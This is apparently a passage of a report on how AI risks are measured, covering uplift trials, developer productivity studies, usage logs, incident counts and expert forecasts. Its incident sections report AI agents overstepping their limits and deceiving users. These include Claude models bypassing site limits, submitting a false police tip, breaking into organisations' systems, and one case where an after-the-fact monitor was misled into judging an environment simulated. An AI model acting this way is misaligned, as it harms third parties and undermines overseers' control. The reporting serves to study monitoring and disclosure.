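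Weak elicitation can also produce a null result. The laboratory participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. Using the models more might not have helped, since heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users, but skilled prompting or better software might have. Most of the participants were undergraduates on an hourly wage, whereas an attacker could spend months learning which questions work. An average over ordinary novices can also hide a large benefit to a few people, and a serious attack may require only a few. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case.

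### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software allows a more realistic test, because researchers can study people's actual work without putting anyone in danger. In early 2025, AI models already had impressive scores on programming benchmarks. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

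| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |

The interval barely excludes zero, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain. It is much clearer that people's beliefs were wrong, since even the most favourable end of the interval is far from a 20% saving.

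The setting helps explain the result. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held changes to high standards. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, people who used AI to build a simple web server finished 56% faster. Both results can be right, because an expert working on a familiar project has less to gain from AI than someone doing a small, self-contained task.

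Impressions of how much AI helped were also unreliable in the laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of value. Surveys are quick and cheap, but figures like these cannot replace a measured effect.

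The measured effect also depends on what researchers count. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one cause in data from 718 firms, where reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision after the firms adopted agents. In the laboratory trial, AI users were similarly further along at almost every step but no more likely to finish the core tasks. The rate of finished work matters most for risk, though people who get further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

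### What the follow-up changed

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, but together they mean that the 19% slowdown found in the first study is no longer a good description of AI's effect on experienced developers.

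METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the experiment missed the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

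A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical case where AI halves the time on a third of tasks and developers withhold those tasks, a trial might find a 4% saving on the rest when the true saving across all tasks is about 19%. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's data. The saving was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

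As AI becomes part of ordinary tools, it gets harder to keep the comparison group in trials of dangerous skills from using it. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still admitted using AI occasionally. A comparison group without AI remains the right one for measuring everything AI has added, but it will be harder to recruit and less like people outside the trial.

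### Trials that finish after their models are out of date

The laboratory trial started in June 2025 and published its results in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working. If task horizons in biology double every four months, as they do in software, they grew fourfold between the start of the trial and its publication, and almost twentyfold by December 2026. The trial is still good evidence about mid-2025 models, but it sets no upper limit on uplift from Claude Fable 5.2.

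Shorter trials reduce the delay. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

Since everyone had a good model, nobody had a strong reason to refuse. But the pilot measures uplift over Opus 4.6, not over the internet. To find the total uplift over the internet, researchers would have to multiply 1.8 by the uplift from Opus 4.6, and the errors in the two figures would compound. An eight-hour task also can't show whether someone would persist through weeks of failed laboratory work.

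### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to fill the gaps between trials with a regression, a formula that analysts fit to past results:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a new model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. Analysts would estimate the β values from trials of older models and then predict the uplift of a minor new version from its scores alone. They would run new human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set limit.

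Fitting the formula would require more trials than anyone has run. With two benchmarks and a constant, it has three unknowns, so it would fit results for three models perfectly even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them predicts uplift. A single capability index would be a more practical predictor.

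Even with one index, detecting a trend in uplift could take many trials. Suppose uplift doubles over 30 index points and the tested models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If every trial were as imprecise as the main laboratory result, an 80% chance of detecting the trend would require about 60 trials and more than 9,000 participants in total. Halving each trial's error would reduce the number of trials to about 15, but doing so through size alone would require four times as many people per trial, so the total number of participants would stay about the same.

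Using easier tasks is a cheaper way to gain precision. The error for the cell-growing task was about a fifth of the error for the main outcome because more than half of the participants succeeded. But an easy task cannot show a large uplift. If 55% of participants succeed without AI, the success rate with AI can be at most about 1.8 times as high.

It is also unclear how closely uplift follows benchmark scores. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and for about two and a half weeks its users mostly went back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which their code was accepted into projects barely changed. METR's pilot, by contrast, found a large benefit from Fable 5, though it compared Fable 5 with an older model. Slow code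 review could explain why a better model speeds up individual tasks but doesn't get more code accepted. A formula fitted to one of these outcomes would predict the other badly.

The prediction is least reliable for the models that matter most. With 15 of the more precise trials, the 95% margin around the trend line would be about 18% either way for a model in the middle of the data. For a model 30 points higher on Anthropic's index, which is about the gap between o3 (used in the computer study) and Fable 5.2, the margin would be a factor of 1.7 either way.

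Even this wide margin assumes that the trend continues in a straight line. Once a benchmark is saturated, the prediction stops rising, even if uplift continues to grow. A model that could run automated laboratory equipment might remove the hands-on difficulties that held back the novices in 2025, and no trial from that year would show this in advance. The formula could also overestimate uplift if companies train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. It is reasonable to use the formula for a minor update that scores within the range of models already tested on people, but a model that scores above that range needs a new trial.

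## Evidence from real use, and the problem of breadth

An uplift trial studies one task, with volunteers the researchers have recruited and briefed. After release, the same model may help a nurse check a dose, a teenager get over a break-up and a clerk repair a spreadsheet within the same minute. Whether an answer does harm depends on the user, their purpose, the setting and the tools the model can use. Wrong advice about mixing medicines is harmless in a novelist's draft but could kill someone who is ill at home, and the danger grows if the model can also order the medicines from a pharmacy.

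Nobody can test every combination of user, purpose, setting and tools. Suppose a developer distinguishes 20 kinds of user, 100 purposes and 10 settings, and the model can connect to any of 10 tools. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 1,024 combinations of tools and more than 20 million situations altogether. Ten thousand tests would cover at most one situation in 2,000.

Testing can work because most of these situations are alike. A model that converts pounds to kilograms correctly for a nurse will also do it for a cook. But testers often don't learn which differences matter until something has gone wrong.

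### What ten thousand clean tests leave open

Suppose testers draw 10,000 conversations at random from real use and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same ceiling on the failure rate for any large set of tests without failures. At a billion conversations a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but these tests can't establish that. Lowering the ceiling to 1,000 failures a day would take three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure, and if they miss half, the ceiling doubles.

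Targeted tests do much better than random ones when testers know what to target. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in crisis, and the model fails only in those conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. If the model passed all ten, its failure rate in crisis conversations could still be as high as 26%, which would mean about 260,000 failures a day if there were a million crisis conversations daily. If the testers used all 10,000 tests on crisis conversations and again found no failures, the upper limit would be about 300 a day, but they would learn nothing about failures in other conversations.

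The crisis example is close to a real case. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. Early lists of AI risks barely mentioned this situation. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, consulted more than 50 experts about national security and described digital, physical and political risks. They also urged officials to think about unintentional and incidental harms. This was good advice, but the category is too broad for a tester to know which conversations to write.

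OpenAI's figure counts people in danger, not people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have sought help because of it. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how the model answered, what the users did next, and how similar people fared without a chatbot.

Even the count is easily distorted when cases are rare. If the true share of users were 0.05%, a classifier that found every real case but wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 would flag about 0.15%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly.

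### What people use chatbots for

Usage studies show assessors which situations are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Automated classifiers labelled the messages, so the researchers did not have to read them. By the end of the period, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day by then, so even 1.9% was almost 50 million a day.

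Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to work tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations. Its September 2025 edition used a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from customers who connect their own software to the model. Coding made up 36% of the app sample. Customers gave Claude a whole task in 77% of their records, while app users did so in about half of their conversations. This difference matters for accidents because a person who works through a problem with the model has more chances to notice a mistake.

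The two companies' figures for programming differ widely, partly because one study counts messages and the other conversations, but mostly because Claude attracts programmers. A safety test weighted by ChatGPT's consumer traffic would therefore contain too little coding to assess Claude well. Even within one product, a short list of uses misses most conversations. In the Economic Index's sample from November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up only 24% of conversations in the Claude app.

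Researchers can also search the logs for harm. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe "reality distortion", in which the model gives false information that the user believes, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. "Action distortion", in which users carry out decisions that the model scripted word for word, occurred in about one in 6,000. A random test of 10,000 conversations would miss a problem this rare about one time in five. Transcripts rarely show what users went on to believe or do, so these rates are better evidence of how the conversations went than of how many people were harmed.

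### What the logs leave out

The ChatGPT study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users had deleted, and users who had opted out of training on their data. There are good privacy reasons for this, but safety assessors particularly want to know about children and people with something to hide.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected such gaps for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, keeps running, serves its users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules, and benefits society. How people interact with AI came up relatively more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take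 as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

Several of the gaps concern the user. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, cannot show why someone made a request, and one workshop participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Closer analysis would help but would also intrude on privacy, since timestamps and activity details can identify a person even without a name. Employers may also miss some of their staff's AI use, because people who have an approved tool may still ask some questions through a personal account.

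The largest gap is open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers without sending a record to the developer. They trail the best closed models by only months, so they are capable enough to matter. Their absence also biases the trend in the data companies do have. If a company bans 1,000 fraudsters and 600 switch to an open-weight model, misuse in its logs falls by 1,000 accounts even though only 400 people have stopped.

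The NIST report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It can't show how often each difficulty leads to harm, because it is based on what people chose to say and write. Its literature search also ended in June 2025, before the wave of incidents with AI agents in 2026.

### What a count of incidents can show

Incident databases collect cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They are most useful for identifying which uses to include in a risk estimate, since one well-documented case proves that a type of incident can happen. They are much worse at showing how often it happens. Each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and a participant in the NIST workshops complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. Other participants noted that companies have little incentive to report.

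*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It contained 44 cases when they were counted. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence well would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. Deceptive agents also make better stories and are more likely to be written up, so the 25 cases don't show that most misbehaving agents deceive people.

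The catalogue also lacks a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have occurred. Forty-four cases would be alarming in a million agent runs but remarkably few in ten billion. If the number of runs doubled each year and agents behaved as before, the count would also double each year, but the risk per run would stay the same.

Analysts can estimate how many incidents go unrecorded by comparing two databases, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database then contains 40% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 80/0.4, or 200. The two databases together cover 140, so 60 are in neither. For AI, this estimate would probably be too low, because both databases draw on the news and miss the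 same incidents that get little coverage.

Some harms never become incidents. Rao and colleagues cite the problem of harm that is spread across thousands of people and can't be detected in any one of them. If advice from chatbots made a common illness 1% more frequent, no patient could know whether the advice had caused their case, and nobody would file a report. Researchers would have to look for the effect in population statistics.

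### Companies' reports of misuse

AI companies also publish accounts of criminals and spies caught using their models. These reports contain details that outsiders can't get, such as which steps an attacker delegated to the model. They can show whether a kind of attack happens at all, as with the largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. But Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled crime remains limited.

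The number of published cases is the product of several unknown quantities:

published cases = true cases × share on the company's models × share detected × share disclosed

If the three shares were 10%, 20% and 50%, ten published cases would imply 1,000 actual cases. If each share were twice as large, the same ten would imply 125. A rise in published cases from one report to the next could therefore come from more crime, better detection or greater openness, and a forecaster who reads it as a crime trend needs some evidence that detection and openness stayed constant.

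Companies also have mixed incentives to report misuse. Reporting it shows that a company is vigilant, but also brings bad press for its product. Competitors that never search their logs have nothing to report and may look safer.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A disclosure from October 2026 lets us trace one incident from when it happened to how it was counted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

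In the best-documented case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model filled in the tip form as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

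Choosing pages at random is a sensible way to reach situations that nobody would think to list, and it worked here, although on a live website. As a safeguard, Claude's instructions listed forbidden actions, such as logging in and sharing personal information, but the list did not include submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. By then they had held the tip for 81 days, but because it was anonymous, they had no reason to suspect an AI. A reporting system that relies on victims would have missed this case, just as the FBI's count misses people who never realise that a voice was cloned.

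Delays like this make recent counts too low, and the error grows when incidents are increasing. If the number of incidents doubled every four months and each took 72 days to surface, about a third of the incidents to date would be unknown at any moment. With a seven-month delay, about 70% would be unknown.

A seven-month delay is realistic. In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated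 first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found nothing else of similar or worse severity. That result did not rule out milder cases, and the police tip came to light less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result.

The four break-ins comprised seven test runs, because one model attacked the same target in four runs. How rare they look depends almost entirely on the denominator:

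| What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in among all 481 million transcripts searched | about 1 in 69 million |
| Runs with a break-in among the 141,000 transcripts first scanned | about 1 in 23,500 |
| Severely harmful actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% |
| The same for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

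Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no occasion to attack anyone, so the first rate is weak evidence about its tendencies. The simulated exercise isolates the dangerous situation, though Claude may behave differently on the real internet. A forecaster needs both the rate within that situation and an estimate of how often it will arise. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests, but says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

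Automated monitors could shorten the delays, but they also miss some incidents. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three July incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Based on the model's written reasoning, the monitor classified the whole environment as simulated.

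Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. The police tip supports this, since nobody acted on it, but that was because a spam filter caught it. The police said that their safeguards did not make it less serious for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". For most of the other cases, readers have to rely on Anthropic, which withheld the organisations' names and some details to protect those organisations' systems.

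Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is probably right, given how late Anthropic found several of its own. Disclosure rules are only beginning to form. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, US officials said they now required companies to notify affected parties. That requirement should make known incidents public sooner, but it does not address incidents that companies have failed to detect.

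### Ways to narrow the problem

Assessors who cannot examine every use often restrict the scope. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report concentrates on risks at the frontier of capability, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Bommasani and colleagues left out effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse. A narrower scope allows deeper work, and it does no harm if someone else covers the rest, as Bengio and colleagues expect a United Nations panel to do. The approach fails when no assessment covers a harm, or when readers take "no serious risk found" to include subjects that nobody examined.

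Another way to choose is by severity. One of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". This can neglect harms that are individually small but very common. An event that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A fault that kills one in ten million users each year has the same expected toll if a billion people use the product, but a list of catastrophes would include only the first. Catastrophes still deserve extra weight before release, because the first evidence of one may arrive too late to act on.

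Sampling by use corrects for this bias by testing situations in proportion to how often they occur, which usage studies can estimate. It works well for accidents and bad advice. But the estimates go out of date as people find new uses, and proportional sampling includes almost no tests of rare situations, such as an attempt to make a weapon. It is better to draw some tests from ordinary use and aim the rest at situations where a failure would be serious. To estimate an overall failure rate, analysts can then weight the targeted results by how often those situations occur in real use.

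Staged release lets developers find failures in real use that testers did not think of. Suppose a developer offers a new model to 1% of its users for a week, and the full service handles a billion conversations a day. The trial would cover 70 million conversations, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be expected to happen about seven times. If monitors recognised every case, the developer would almost certainly see at least one. If they recognised one case in ten, the chance would be only about 50%. Detecting rare failures therefore depends as much on the quality of monitoring as on the size of the trial.

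Rao and colleagues collected reasons why monitoring on this scale is difficult. Real conversations often have no answer key, human reviewers can't keep up, and pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users. A week is also too short to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and patient attackers may wait for the full release. The developer needs to decide beforehand which findings would stop the rollout, because commercial pressure to continue will be strong once customers are waiting.

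A developer can also stage access to an open-weight model on its own servers before releasing the weights, but any failure the trial misses will remain in the copies people download.

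## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Usage records and incident reports describe harm that has already happened. To judge the coming year, assessors also have to ask people what they expect, and how much weight those opinions deserve depends on the forecasters' track record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war. Tetlock began to score experts' predictions against events, and researchers now do the same for AI.

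### Collecting forecasts

The simplest method is to survey many people once. In a Delphi survey, experts rate each risk anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' reasoning between rounds, which limits the pressure to conform (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). A tournament rewards the most accurate participants. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

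The Forecasting Research Institute tracks how opinions about AI change by putting new questions to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys 339 experts every month, along with members of the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions with near deadlines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Questions about AI risk often concern events decades away, and no one has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

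### Scoring them

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under this formula, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while one who says 10% to sound more certain can expect 0.25.

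Researchers can learn little from a single score, because events with a 30% chance do happen. With many questions, they can also check calibration, such as whether events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues did this for about a million resolved questions on four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred.

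That result offers only limited reassurance about AI forecasts. Gilead told the Israeli newspaper Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics, and that accuracy fell for events further in the future. The science site Hayadan adds that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology and military conflict, and underestimated it for events in elections.

### The record on capability

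Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores for June 2022. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast was slightly too high for one test, which measured how accurately image classifiers label deliberately altered pictures.

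A larger check came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* describes how superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. Four of them were about MATH, MMLU, a reading test and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

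Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, giving that forecast a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Superforecasters did better on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, that both groups beat educated members of the public, and that both overestimated progress in climate technology.

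Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%, about eight times higher. This was the question people most wanted to settle, but the two groups tied on accuracy over three years, so their records give no reason to prefer either number.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026:

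| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, a LEAP panellist: 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: a task horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
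| AI researchers, in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extreme, was also a little too fast, as events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. But its revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

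Todd's comparison is limited evidence about who forecasts best. Most of the rows depend on models improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. In a fast period, the most bullish group will look wise even if its reasons were no better than anyone else's. Company leaders have better information because they see unreleased models, but they also have a commercial motive to promise a lot, and their forecasts would look much worse in a slower period.

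Group medians also hide wide disagreement. LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems in September 2026. If the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score (squared error, where lower is better) of 0.04, and a forecast of 30% will have a score of 0.49.

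Some capability forecasts were too low, but others were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also close on programming and on a test of AI research. Their only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. They forecast higher scores for 2025 than most of the LEAP panel later forecast for 2026, so forecasts depended heavily on who was asked.

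### The 2025 survey on biological risk

For a safety assessment, a capability forecast is only useful together with a forecast of the harm that would follow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked for both. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities:

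| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants in a survey thought that AI would not match the top team on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than they had predicted.

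Later forecasts do not support the fivefold increase in risk that the experts' answers, taken literally, imply for that spring. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result. Their median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. These were different people, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the second group evidently did not think that a passed test had multiplied the risk by five.

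One reason may be that people read more into a hypothetical test result than a real one. In early 2025, the prospect of AI matching top virologists on the test by 2026 would have suggested a world in which AI was transforming laboratory work. When AI did match them, laboratories looked much as before. The 1.5% forecast is therefore better evidence of how seriously experts took the test in advance than of the risk after o3 passed it.

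The safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Since the baseline is 0.3%, that would remove about 90% of the added risk. This is encouraging, but it depends on two demanding conditions. Frontier models must be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and major economies must make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Capable open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the first condition is only partly met and the 0.4% does not describe the present risk.

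### Harm that came later or smaller than expected

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the laboratory trial in which novices tried to complete steps towards producing a virus. The forecasters overestimated AI's help:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
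| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, perhaps because people who know a technique well forget how hard it is to learn. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial showing fivefold uplift, their median was 0.7%. That implies a fivefold gain for novices would raise the total risk by much less than fivefold, which makes sense because the question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

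Election deepfakes are a better-known case. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with elections due in many large countries. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported at the end of the year that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of political AI content from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

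Meta's figure omits fakes that fact-checkers never noticed, and the company has an interest in the answer. Still, nobody has produced good evidence that deepfakes decided a major election in 2024. The forecasters correctly predicted that convincing fakes would be cheap to make, but they wrongly assumed that a shortage of such fakes had limited political deception. People have long spread false claims with miscaptioned photographs and plain text, and most voters already distrust material that contradicts their side.

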